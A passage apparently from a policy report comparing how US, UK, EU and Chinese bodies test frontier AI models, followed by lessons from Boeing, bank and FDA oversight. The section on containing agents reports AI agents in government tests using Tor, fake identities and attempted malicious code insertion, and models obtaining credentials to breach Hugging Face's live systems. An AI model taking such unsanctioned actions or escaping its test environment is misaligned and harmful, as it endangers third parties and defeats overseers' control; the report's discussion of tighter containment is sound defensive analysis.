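One technical remedy is **confidential computing**, which uses chips that keep data encrypted in memory while they process it. The developer could put its weights on such a machine and the auditor could send its tests there, without the auditor seeing the weights or the developer seeing the tests. The machine can also issue a signed record of the software it is running. Together with an agreed digital fingerprint of the weights, that record could help show that the auditor is testing the model the developer sells. However, both sides would have to trust the chipmaker, and the developer would have to agree to put its weights on the machine.

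Testers could also reach a model through a cloud company that already offers it, which might make it harder for the developer to watch the tests. But Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, so these cloud companies aren't neutral either.

A cheaper step is to develop tests on open-weight models and run only the finished version on the closed model. That gives the developer less time to see the tests and prepare for them. In July 2026 AISI found that two leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. That makes the open-weight models good enough for finding faults in a test, but they can't replace the closed model in the final test, because two models with similar scores may fail in different ways.

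A contract could deal with some of the other problems by guaranteeing a minimum speed, forbidding the company to keep the test data or train on it, and requiring notice before any change to the model. It could also let testers finish work they have started, even if the company ends the wider agreement. Governments can pay for their own tokens, since AISI's figures suggest that most ordinary tests are affordable. Paying wouldn't prevent a company from withdrawing the model, but testers wouldn't depend on the company for free tokens.

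No contract with Anthropic could have overridden the American government's order in June. Woodward and Rogoyski want access guarantees between governments, and they also want smaller countries to pool computing capacity and run open-weight models themselves. A country that ran its own models would keep some AI capability during a dispute, but its auditors still couldn't finish testing a closed model they could no longer access.

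### Keeping the agents inside the test

A government that runs its own test environment also has to contain what it tests. On July 28, 2026, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They found that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. In the most serious case, which involved fake identities, it tried to insert malicious code into a public software project.

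AISI had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and had turned off the developers' cyber filters. The unsanctioned actions had begun on July 25, but AISI had no system for watching this test as it ran. It stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the security alert. Its investigation found no evidence of real-world harm, though in several cases only a watchful person had prevented it.

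AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. By October 1 it had tightened its controls on internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. It could then resume most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

The Australian government published similar advice in November. *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) recommends that testers work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools, give it passwords and keys that expire quickly, and rehearse an emergency shutdown. It also says they should not rely only on instructions to the model or on its built-in safeguards. This is especially relevant to auditors, because they often turn the safeguards off.

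Tighter controls can make a test less realistic. Without internet access, an agent may fail at an attack it could carry out with tools from the web. Testers can reduce this problem by copying the tools into the sandbox beforehand, but they have to guess which ones the agent will need.

Testing a closed model on its developer's servers also requires a connection to the outside. Testers can restrict the connection to those servers, but they may overlook another way out. OpenAI made a similar mistake in July 2026, when it tested several models in an environment it believed was isolated. The models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. If a government had the weights on its own machine, it could test a model with no outside connection, but it would have to protect the weights from theft.

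## How does the structure of the state change what auditors can do?

Suppose government testers find that an unreleased model can break into a hospital's network. In Brussels, the Commission could order the company to keep the model off the market. In London, AISI would tell the company and might later publish the result, but the company could release the model anyway. In Washington, CAISI would tell the company and other parts of the government, and the public probably wouldn't hear about it. Officials in Beijing could stop the service from launching, but they might never run that test, because China's pre-release checks mostly cover the content of a model's answers.

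| Body | Job | Legal footing | Place in government | What it publishes | Who must act on its findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (US) | Tests models for national security risks | Voluntary agreements; no law sets out its job | Commerce Department, with growing White House control | No model reports since June 2026 | Nobody |
| AISI (UK) | Tests models and researches safety | No statutory powers | Science and technology department | Test results, including damaging ones | Nobody |
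| EU AI Office | Enforces the rules for general-purpose models | AI Act | European Commission | Little so far about individual companies | The company, if the Commission issues an order |
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Clears public AI services before launch | Binding administrative rules | State regulator under a Communist Party commission | Names and purposes of approved systems | The company, which needs clearance to launch |

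### The United States in 2026

Congress has never defined CAISI's job in law, so the White House can change it by instruction, and did so several times in 2026.

In April the Commerce Department put Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, in charge of the center, but the White House forced Burns out four days later. In February the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, replaced Burns.

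In May, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, but the White House had it take the announcement down while officials finished an executive order on AI. President Trump was due to sign a broad version of the order on May 21 but postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders, according to Mitchell (2026), *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*. Some industry officials wanted to cut the draft's review period from 90 days to 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The final order set it at 30 days.

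The order that Trump signed on June 2 put the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks, ahead of CAISI. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to qualify for the voluntary review. The director must first consult several officials named in the White House text, none of them from the Commerce Department. Commerce helps design the classified test only as one of the departments that the lead agencies consult. The May draft left the commerce secretary out of even that role, and the instruction to work through the head of NIST, CAISI's parent institute, appeared only in the final version, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

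Three days later Trump sent 15 senior officials a memorandum on AI and national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The addressees include the head of the government's personnel office but not the commerce secretary.

The following week, news reports said that the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out the order. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story reprinted in Hindustan Times, cited unnamed sources who said some officials resented this. They thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI lobbied to preserve the center's power, while Sacks warned that heavy testing by anyone could slow new models.

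The Commerce Department issued the June order against foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. CAISI, which is part of the department, had apparently tested one of the models only days earlier, and Fall had reportedly been briefed on what that model could do. But Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle among people with influence over the president, including Sacks, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Transformer concludes that CAISI's evaluations seem to have had little influence, but this is an outsider's judgment, since nobody has published the evaluations or the advice that went with them.

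The American government was strong enough to take two leading models away from foreign customers within days, faster than the Commission could normally have done it. But no rule connected that decision to a test. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this an "expertise-authority gap", in which the officials who know most about models have little power over them, and the officials with power can't evaluate a model themselves.

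Fall resigned as director in July after three months. According to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*, the Commerce Department gave no reason, and Arvind Raman, who runs the institute above CAISI, also became CAISI's acting director. The administration finished its framework for testing models in August but still had not published it more than a month after the June order's deadline, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Developers could presumably read the terms on which the government would test their models, but the public could not.

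### Closer to the president

On October 4 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI, which he had just ordered the government to call "super intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the personnel office. It reports to Trump and Wiles, and has 120 days to assess the risks and recommend what the government should do, according to LBC's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy* (2026). Its report is therefore due around the beginning of February 2027.

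The Force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), but its leaders run agencies that have some. Its vice chair, Scott Kupor, said in October that the government would not "just sit around and wait" for companies to report on their own work (MeriTalk, *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*). He talked about outside auditors whose work officials could verify. Neither his remarks nor the announcement of the Force gave CAISSI, as the center was by then called, a specific role in this.

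On October 12, CNA carried a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A Commerce official said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both six months earlier to help manage the center. If so, the White House already shared control of CAISI when the center's reports stopped in June. In November, two former officials described informal reporting to a White House office, which may well be the same change at a different stage.

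The center may have gained influence. Its problem in June was that decision-makers could ignore it. That is harder to do when its testers work down the corridor from Kratsios, and a White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. More attention could also bring the center more money.

Critics see the same events as a loss of independence. In Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy group, argues that the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy, to the detriment of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

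So far, more evidence supports the critics. The White House removed a director, and its officials took down an announcement and stopped the reports. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. The center's budget was still $10 million a year in November. If a CAISI finding delayed or changed a release, that would show a real gain in influence and be the best evidence against the critics. This may already have happened, but the secrecy that worries Toh would hide it.

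### Britain's start-up inside government

AISI has no more legal power than CAISI, and its standing also depends on people in high office. Besides its ties to the intelligence agencies, AISI has direct access to the prime minister, whose AI adviser, Jade Leung, is also AISI's chief technology officer. Transformer found that AISI seemed to have more influence across the government than CAISI, and that AISI's work informed what regulators do.

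In some ways the start-up model suits an auditor. AISI can change its research plans when a new kind of model appears, and drop work that isn't producing results. If its testers find something alarming, Leung can raise it with the prime minister without waiting for other departments to comment.

AISI could also lose its political support. The next prime minister may want a different adviser, and a science minister could tell AISI to stop publishing, much as Cairncross told CAISI. No statute would prevent it. The department that houses AISI also wants AI companies to invest in Britain, so a minister might find a damaging report inconvenient. As far as outsiders know, no minister has stopped a report so far, and AISI published its unflattering results on GPT-6 Astra while the government was trying to stay on good terms with OpenAI. That's encouraging about the current ministers, but it is weak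 evidence of what later ones would do.

### Brussels and the national authorities

The AI Act concentrates authority over models in the AI Office but divides authority over the products that companies build with them. The Office also oversees compliance with the Act's bans and transparency rules for AI systems made by the same company as the underlying model, and for systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities oversee other companies' systems, according to The Brussels Times, and the European Data Protection Supervisor oversees those of the EU's own institutions.

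If a hospital in Spain used OpenAI's own chatbot, the AI Office would therefore supervise the product. If the hospital bought a similar chatbot from a Spanish start-up that used OpenAI's model, a Spanish authority would be responsible for the chatbot and the AI Office for the model. A patient given dangerous advice wouldn't know whether the fault lay in the chatbot or the model, and the two authorities would have to share what they knew to find out.

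Many member states were slow to set up their authorities. By March 2026, only 8 of the 27 had told the Commission who their single point of contact was, though the deadline was August 2, 2025. The figure comes from a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The Office can still test frontier models. But people who use AI products often notice faults in the underlying model first, and a country without a working authority has nobody to collect their reports and pass them on.

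After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about it from a company blog post. The Office's enforcement powers were still weeks from taking effect. Since then, the Commission has opened channels for complaints from the public, reports by businesses that build on a developer's model, and whistleblowers. All three could bring in information that developers did not choose to send.

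The Office has less formal autonomy than a central bank. It is part of the Commission, which makes the final decision on orders and fines and also wants Europe to attract AI investment and stay on good terms with Washington. The scientific panel offers some protection, because the Commission would find it awkward to do nothing after an alert from the panel, but an alert does not compel it to act.

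### Who tests models in China?

China has the clearest legal barrier before release. Article 17 of its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, requires providers to register and undergo a security assessment before releasing services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) explains. In practice, this covers every AI service open to the public. Providers must also meet a national standard for generative AI security, GB/T 45654-2025, according to *Boiling the Frog* (2026).

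The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, runs the process, which Pi, Li and Singh (2026) describe in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis*. The company first assesses its own system, using a template the CAC has written for that type of algorithm. For a large model, it also submits its rules for labelling data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Staff at a local CAC office then consult the company and test the model, often in several rounds, although no regulation explicitly provides for this stage. Once the system is registered, the company has ten working days to report any change to what it filed.

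A company that skips the process may be unable to launch, or may have to take its service down or pay a fine. In extreme cases, the people responsible can face criminal charges. Some app stores won't list a new AI app without a registration number. By November 2025 the register held 5,822 algorithms from 3,787 organisations, 76 percent of which had registered only one. DeepSeek, whose model startled the industry in January 2025, first appeared in the June 2024 batch. The public can see little beyond each system's name, owner and purpose, and has to download these in Word documents.

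The CAC thus has strong control over which AI services reach the public, but it mostly checks them for forbidden content. Its head, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's Propaganda Department. The assessment is more likely to catch a chatbot that criticises the party leadership than one that could break into a hospital's network. Compliance Week argues that China could extend the assessment to dangerous abilities without any new legal theory, but would need new standards for what triggers a review and what evidence a company must file. The process also starts only when a company wants to offer a service to the public, so a company could use a dangerous model internally without an assessment.

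Another gap is that China's rules did not yet cover AI agents when *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviewed them, although they covered AI output more completely than any other regime it compared. Officials are working on rules for agents. Under a framework described in *Boiling the Frog*, regulators in sensitive industries would decide where companies may use agents, and could require registration, testing and recalls.

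China has people who can test for dangerous abilities, but most of them work outside the CAC. In February 2025 several institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as China's self-declared counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. The association is a network and does not test models itself, but some of its members do. One is the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, which also trains its own models and so might be testing a competitor's. Another member, the government research academy CAICT, runs safety tests for companies that sign up, then issues certificates and publishes results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Because these tests are voluntary, a company that expects to do badly can avoid them.

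Sources disagree about whether the CAC could take on this work. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* argues that Chinese regulators have all the authority and capacity they need, because they already enforce content rules far more burdensome than any Western rule on catastrophic risk. Asia Society sees no body in Beijing with clear authority to evaluate frontier risks, and says China's technical institutes appear to lack the ties to security agencies that would let them test models in classified conditions. Pi and colleagues doubt that officials can fully verify even the information companies already file.

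The optimists are right that the regulator has the authority to demand tests. Companies that filter their training data because the CAC insists on it would probably run a weapons test if the CAC insisted on that too. But authority doesn't give officials the expertise to judge the results. An official with a list of forbidden topics can tell whether a chatbot has broken the rules, but needs a specialist to tell whether its advice on growing a virus would work.

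### Placing the bodies

The Atkinson and Coleman scheme classifies the network around a policy, so the same agency can fall into different categories for different jobs. This is why China has two rows in the table.

| Body and job | Autonomy | Authority | Organised interests | Closest network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI, testing models | Low, mainly because of the White House | Spread over many agencies; the president's circle settles disputes | Strong companies that disagree | Parentela pluralist |
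| AISI, testing models | Fairly high in research, low over access | Dispersed among regulators | A few companies that own what AISI needs | Pressure pluralist |
| EU AI Office, supervising models | High in law, barely tested | Concentrated in the Commission | Strong companies, no single voice | Concertation |
| CAC, content | High | Concentrated | Thousands of companies that file separately | State-directed |
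| China, dangerous abilities | Low | Dispersed | Laboratories with the expertise officials lack | Clientele pluralist |

CAISI's network is the hardest to classify. It partly fits the parentela type, in which groups succeed by being close to the ruling party. Sacks's reported calls to the president in May are an example, and Anthropic's troubles also fit, because a company that falls out of favor does badly in such a network. OpenAI's experience fits less well, because it had access to the administration and wanted CAISI strengthened, but the reports stopped anyway. In 2026 half a dozen agencies were still competing to be in charge, so the network lacked the concentrated authority that a state-directed type needs, though someone who gives more weight to the NSA and Cairncross might classify it that way.

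**AISI** chooses what to study and publishes results that companies dislike, so it has its own aims. But the companies still decide whether it gets early access to a model, within limits set by the US government. A reader who thinks access matters more than research freedom could reasonably move AISI to the clientele row.

The **EU AI Office** prefers dialogue to orders, and can accept a company's commitments instead of imposing its own terms. This resembles concertation, except that no association speaks for the industry. Each company decided for itself whether to sign the code of practice, and Meta refused. The label will have to change if the Office never runs a demanding test of its own, because its autonomy will then exist mainly in the text of the Act.

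The CAC sets the questions, and companies answer them. But its independence from industry is limited, because several local governments reward companies for registering algorithms and so have little reason to want local officials to reject them. Shenzhen, for example, pays up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm.

The two Chinese rows differ from each other more than AISI's row differs from CAISSI's. China has no official body with a clear duty to find out whether a model can help make a weapon. A ranking of whole countries by the strength of their states would miss this gap and put China near the top.

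### How the predictions did

China is a partial counterexample to the prediction, drawn from the theories in the second section, that an agency without its own information would adopt the industry's view of risk. The CAC relies heavily on what companies tell it, but it asks about the risks that concern the Communist Party. An agency can evidently depend on an industry for information and still decide which risks to examine, provided it knows what it wants. The CAC has shown less interest in dangerous abilities, and a laboratory has started to help define those risks. In 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks. China's cybersecurity standards committee also has a framework, which covers weapons and loss of control, but it is not binding.

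In the United States, the government silenced its own testers at CAISI while OpenAI, a leading developer, defended them. The prediction that companies would respond to damaging findings by restricting access did not account for this. OpenAI's support doesn't prove that CAISI was lenient, since a company might well prefer a familiar civilian tester to an intelligence agency that could delay its release. But power-dependence theory describes a bargain between the agency and the company, and in Washington the agency's own superiors were a third party.

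Brussels has not announced any compulsory evaluations, which is consistent with the view that new legal powers achieve little without staff, though it is too early to tell. Thousands of companies have filed with the Chinese register, which supports the counterargument that firms respond to threats even when inspectors are weak, but the filings can't show whether the companies' models became safer.

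The best-supported prediction is that agencies within one country would differ greatly. While CAISI was struggling to be heard, the US nuclear security agency had an established role. It and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024. Checking the other half of the prediction, that two well-equipped agencies would reach similar findings about the same model, requires published results from both, and CAISSI has not published its own since June.

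### What four cases can show

The four bodies differ in too many ways for anyone to say how much the structure of the state matters by itself. CAISI and AISI are the most similar, because both lack legal powers and both have tested models from the same American developers. But AISI has several times as much money, and the developers are based in the United States, as CAISI is. (Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent is American.) The two bodies also answer to governments with different politics. Any of these differences could explain why the developers' safety documents credit AISI with finding vulnerabilities and don't credit CAISI with any.

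Four cases can refute some sweeping claims, because one counterexample is enough. AISI shows that a body can find serious faults in unreleased models without statutory powers. CAISI shows that a tester is not guaranteed any influence just because the leading developers are based in its country. The CAC can block a launch but has no regular test for dangerous abilities, so strong legal powers do not ensure a thorough inspection.

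Changes within one country are better evidence, because much else stays the same. CAISI published reports in the spring of 2026 and stopped in June. Its appropriation and voluntary agreements with the developers did not change in between, so a shortage of money or powers can't explain why it stopped, but an instruction from the White House can. However, officials' views of AI had also changed. Anthropic's Mythos had just convinced many of them that AI was a security problem, and a better-protected agency might also have come under pressure to keep its findings secret.

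AISI's trouble over early access in the autumn supports the same conclusion. Its staff and legal powers stayed much the same, so the change must have come from outside the institute, probably from Washington.

China's register grew rapidly from mid-2023, when the generative AI rules took effect, but this growth doesn't prove that a legal duty works. Companies were also launching far more generative AI products at the time, so filings would have risen even if the share of companies obeying the rules had stayed the same.

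The EU may offer a better test. In August, the AI Office wrote to more than 30 companies about their missing summaries of training data. It had just gained the power to fine them, but had almost the same number of staff as before. If most of the companies now comply, the legal power will be the most likely reason. That would still be a modest result, because checking that a company has published a summary is much easier than checking that its model is safe.

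A similar test could come in the United States. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee took up in June, would write the center's existing job into law. If the center then started publishing again under the same president, that would suggest it had stopped because its job wasn't set in law. But the bill would also raise the center's funding to $20 million, so the extra money could be the reason instead.

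## What happened when other regulators relied on the firms they oversaw?

Like AI agencies, regulators in other industries have depended on the companies they check. In 2024 Stein and colleagues studied nine auditing regimes outside AI to work out who should audit advanced AI and how many public staff it would take. They chose sectors that governments classify as critical infrastructure, kept the ones where firms file many patents, and took a typical product or security system from each. Eight of the regimes are American and cover the airworthiness of civil aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, the risks of securities, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and military contractors. The ninth is the EU's auditing of large online platforms.

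One study rated each auditing regime on "criticality", which combines the uncertainty of the risks, the harm outsiders could suffer, the cost of verifying a firm's claims and the sensitivity of the information an auditor sees. The measures were crude. For uncertainty, the study used the number of pages of international standards in each industry and the share of standards still in draft. Public bodies did more of the auditing themselves where criticality was high and a few firms dominated the market, and less where there were too many products to check. For example, private auditors judge the security of radio devices, and the government checks only the auditors.

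Stein and colleagues turned this into a three-step method for AI. A government first judges how critical an audit is, because critical audits need a public auditor or one the government appoints. It then asks who has the staff, skills and access to do the work, or could get them soonest. Finally, it gives each task to the kind of auditor that fits. Under this method, public bodies should test for dangerous abilities when the tests need access to a model's internals. Private auditors under public oversight could check a company's governance and security and run standard benchmarks, if someone can work out who should pay them.

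Stein and colleagues estimated that a jurisdiction the size of the United States would need hundreds of public auditors. They scaled the staff of other regulators to the size of the American AI industry, which they put at $25 billion in 2024. Scaling from the 1,800 people who work on aircraft gave 600 to 900 auditors, the 1,200 on medical devices gave 100 to 200, and the 40 on nuclear cybersecurity gave 1,250 to 2,000. They called these estimates rough, and the results vary widely depending on which regulator is used. The same method would give higher numbers now because the industry has grown since 2024, but a company that doubles its sales does not need twice as many auditors.

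The study describes who audits in each industry but does not measure whether the audits work. It also could not determine how closely AI resembles the riskiest industries. On a scale from 1 to 3 that averages all the study's conditions, accounting scored 1.43 and nuclear cybersecurity 2.66, while advanced AI could fall anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86.

Boeing's own employees did much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, an airliner that crashed twice in less than five months, killing 346 people. Yet aviation has been cited as a main example of heavy public involvement at every stage of an audit.

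### Boeing engineers acting for the government

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an airliner's design before the plane can carry passengers. The agency has never had enough engineers to check every part, so for decades it has authorised manufacturers' employees to do some of this checking on its behalf. The FAA used to appoint these employees individually, but from 2009 Boeing chose and managed its own under a scheme called Organization Designation Authorization. Boeing's unit for this work had about 1,500 employees while the company was developing the 737 MAX, and the FAA office that oversaw it had 40 to 50.

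The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them further forward, which tended to lift the nose in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that moved part of the tail to push the nose back down. The software relied on a single sensor at a time, so one faulty reading could set it off. In 2016 Boeing raised the maximum tail movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees so that MCAS would also work at low speeds. The FAA officials responsible for pilot training did not learn of the change, and they agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

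Faulty sensors triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. In both cases, the pilots could not stop the software from repeatedly pushing the nose down.

Some Boeing employees were authorised to act for the FAA, but Boeing paid them and decided on their promotions. In September 2020, the House transportation committee reported that a pilot in a Boeing simulator test years earlier had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and had judged the result catastrophic. Some of the employees acting for the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees, 39 percent of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure.

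A panel of aviation authorities from several countries had already reviewed the certification in 2019, at the FAA's request. It concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved in the work, to assess independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate. The FAA could legally have refused approval, but had no reason to because its information about the software was out of date.

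Lack of information only partly explains why the FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying after the Lion Air crash. After that crash, FAA staff estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency reminded pilots how to respond and left the aircraft in service while Boeing worked on new software, and the Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed three months after the analysis.

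Delegation also has a long record of apparent success. No passenger died in an accident on a US airline between February 2009 and April 2018, and manufacturers' employees had certified much of the fleet. A large part of that safety was due to good pilots, maintenance and air traffic control, but the record makes it hard to argue that delegation is always dangerous.

Congress kept the delegation system but changed its rules in December 2020. The FAA now approves the individuals who act for it, and a company that interferes with them faces penalties. Manufacturers must disclose details of safety-critical systems, and the FAA cannot delegate work on a new safety-critical feature until it has reviewed the assumptions about how pilots will react. In 2019, the agency had also taken back responsibility for issuing the final safety certificate for each new MAX. It returned part of this work to Boeing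 in September 2025.

The reforms did not remove the underlying problem. In February 2024, an expert group set up under the 2020 law reported that managers could still retaliate against employees who acted for the FAA, even after Boeing reorganised the unit. In January, a panel had blown off a MAX in flight because the aircraft had left the factory without four bolts. The fault was in manufacturing rather than design, but the FAA had again relied heavily on the company. The agency's head, Michael Whitaker, told senators that it had been too hands-off and had focused on auditing paperwork when it should have done more inspections.

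### Banks that estimated their own risks

Banks have to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, known as capital, so that they can absorb losses. Until 2007, a German bank needed about the same amount of capital for any unsecured loan to a company. This encouraged banks to lend to riskier companies, which paid more interest. Basel II, a set of international rules, then allowed a bank to use its own model to estimate each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year, and to hold less capital against loans to safer borrowers. Supervisors therefore relied on the banks' knowledge of their customers.

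In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2021), Behn, Haselmann and Vig tested these estimates with the German central bank's register of loans. Of the 1,603 banks in their sample, only 45, mostly large ones, applied to use their own models, but these 45 made about half of the loans. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank's capital requirements depended on its own estimates for some loans but not for others.

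This made it possible to compare different banks' estimates for the same borrower. Suppose a toolmaker borrows from two of these banks, and each estimates the chance that the toolmaker will default within a year. The first bank's estimate determines how much capital it needs, while the second bank is still waiting for approval, so its estimate doesn't affect its capital. Because both banks are estimating the same thing, their estimates should be similar on average.

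In fact, for the same company in the same year, estimates were 22 to 29 percent lower when they determined the capital requirement. The totals for all loans show the same bias:

| | Estimate sets the capital requirement | Estimate has no effect on capital |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated chance of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual yearly default rate, 2008–2012 | 2.1–3.0% | 1.9–2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

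The loans with lower estimated risk defaulted more often. Banks also charged more interest on them, which suggests that the banks knew about the risk. Behn and colleagues calculated that if the rules had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76 percent.

Banks' default estimates for existing loans changed little when the loans moved to the new system, so banks do not seem to have simply lowered their old estimates. But in 2009, estimates for loans made in the year after the reform fell short of actual defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more than estimates for loans made in the year before it. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. Banks with little spare capital had the most to gain from low estimates, and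 they gave lower estimates for the same company than better-capitalised banks did.

The underestimation was smaller for companies with a credit rating from an outside agency, which a supervisor could compare with the bank's figure. This suggests that an outside check helps, but the evidence is weak because only 0.1 percent of the companies had such a rating.

Banks' estimates of default rates have since improved. Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Backtesting of Probability of Default Models with Regulatory Data*, a staff paper of the European Banking Authority, examined loans to small and medium-sized companies across the EU from 2017 to 2024. The estimates were on average 1.5 times the actual default rate, and most banks overestimated defaults. About 3 percent of the lending had estimates that were too low, or 16.7 percent under a stricter test that ignores the tendency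 of companies to default at the same time. But some banks were much less cautious than the average, and at the tenth percentile a bank's estimate was only about half the actual default rate.

Casellina and colleagues attribute the recent improvement to better data and wider safety margins. Government support for companies during the pandemic probably also kept defaults down, which makes any forecast look more cautious. The study covers different loans, countries and years from the German one, so it does not show that the earlier findings were wrong. But it is an example of a regulator using its own records to check banks' estimates. The EBA has collected estimates and default rates from banks since 2017, and it also compares banks' models with one another every year.

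### Examiners who work inside the bank

American regulators also station examiners inside the largest banks, sometimes for years. The examiners get daily access to staff and records and learn how the bank works from the people who run it, but they may come to think like those people. In 2009 the New York Federal Reserve asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much before the financial crisis. Beim's interviewees described examiners who deferred to the banks, and one said capture had set in within three weeks on the job.

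Examiners who work on site can still miss important information. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when a trading unit in London lost $6.2 billion. A Senate subcommittee later found that the agency had been slow to notice that the bank had stopped sending regular reports on the unit.

The usual remedy is to rotate examiners. The Comptroller's office, for example, moves the lead examiner at a large bank to another post after about five years. This should weaken personal ties, but the successor has to learn a complicated bank from the beginning.

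The best evidence on rotation comes from smaller banks, where federal and state agencies take turns examining the same bank on a schedule fixed by law. Because the bank does not choose which agency comes next, any consistent difference in the results must come from the examiners. Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi found in 2014 that federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. Where state examiners were more lenient, banks failed more often. The researchers found no sign that examiners were lenient in order to get jobs in the industry. State agencies seemed to worry more about the local economy, and some had fewer resources. Rotating individual examiners within a lenient agency would therefore not have solved the problem, which was exposed because a second agency examined the same banks.

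There is also evidence that close supervision works. In a 2020 study of similar American banks, Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser found that banks that got more of their supervisors' time made less risky loans, without growing more slowly or earning less. The problems with examiners' behavior that Beim found in his interviews are therefore not a reason to keep examiners out of banks.

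### Drug companies that paid for the reviewers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies on fees from the drug companies it regulates. In the 1980s it had too few reviewers and a long backlog of new drugs, and patients' groups were as angry about the delays as the companies were. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay a fee when they apply for approval, and the agency promises to decide on 90 percent of applications by a deadline. The deadline for ordinary drugs was first 12 months and later 10, while the deadline for urgently needed drugs is six months. The fees covered 7 percent of the cost of the review program in 1993 and 78 percent in 2024, according to an FDA official speaking at a meeting reported by RAPS.

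The money sped up drug reviews, as intended. The FDA's drug center grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, and average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that quicker access to new drugs had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that at most about 56,000 had been lost because of drugs the FDA later withdrew.

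But the deadlines also changed how reviewers worked. If the agency missed its targets, it risked losing the fees that paid for its staff. A drug that was already late no longer counted toward the target, so reviewers had less reason to hurry. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that approvals clustered just before the deadline. For urgently needed drugs, the monthly chance of approval was about eight times higher in the sixth month than in the fourth and dropped sharply after the deadline, a peak that did not exist before 1992.

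In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn first reported that 14 percent of drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had a serious safety problem, compared with 3 percent of other drugs. They counted a drug as having a serious safety problem if the FDA withdrew it or added the agency's strongest warning to its label.

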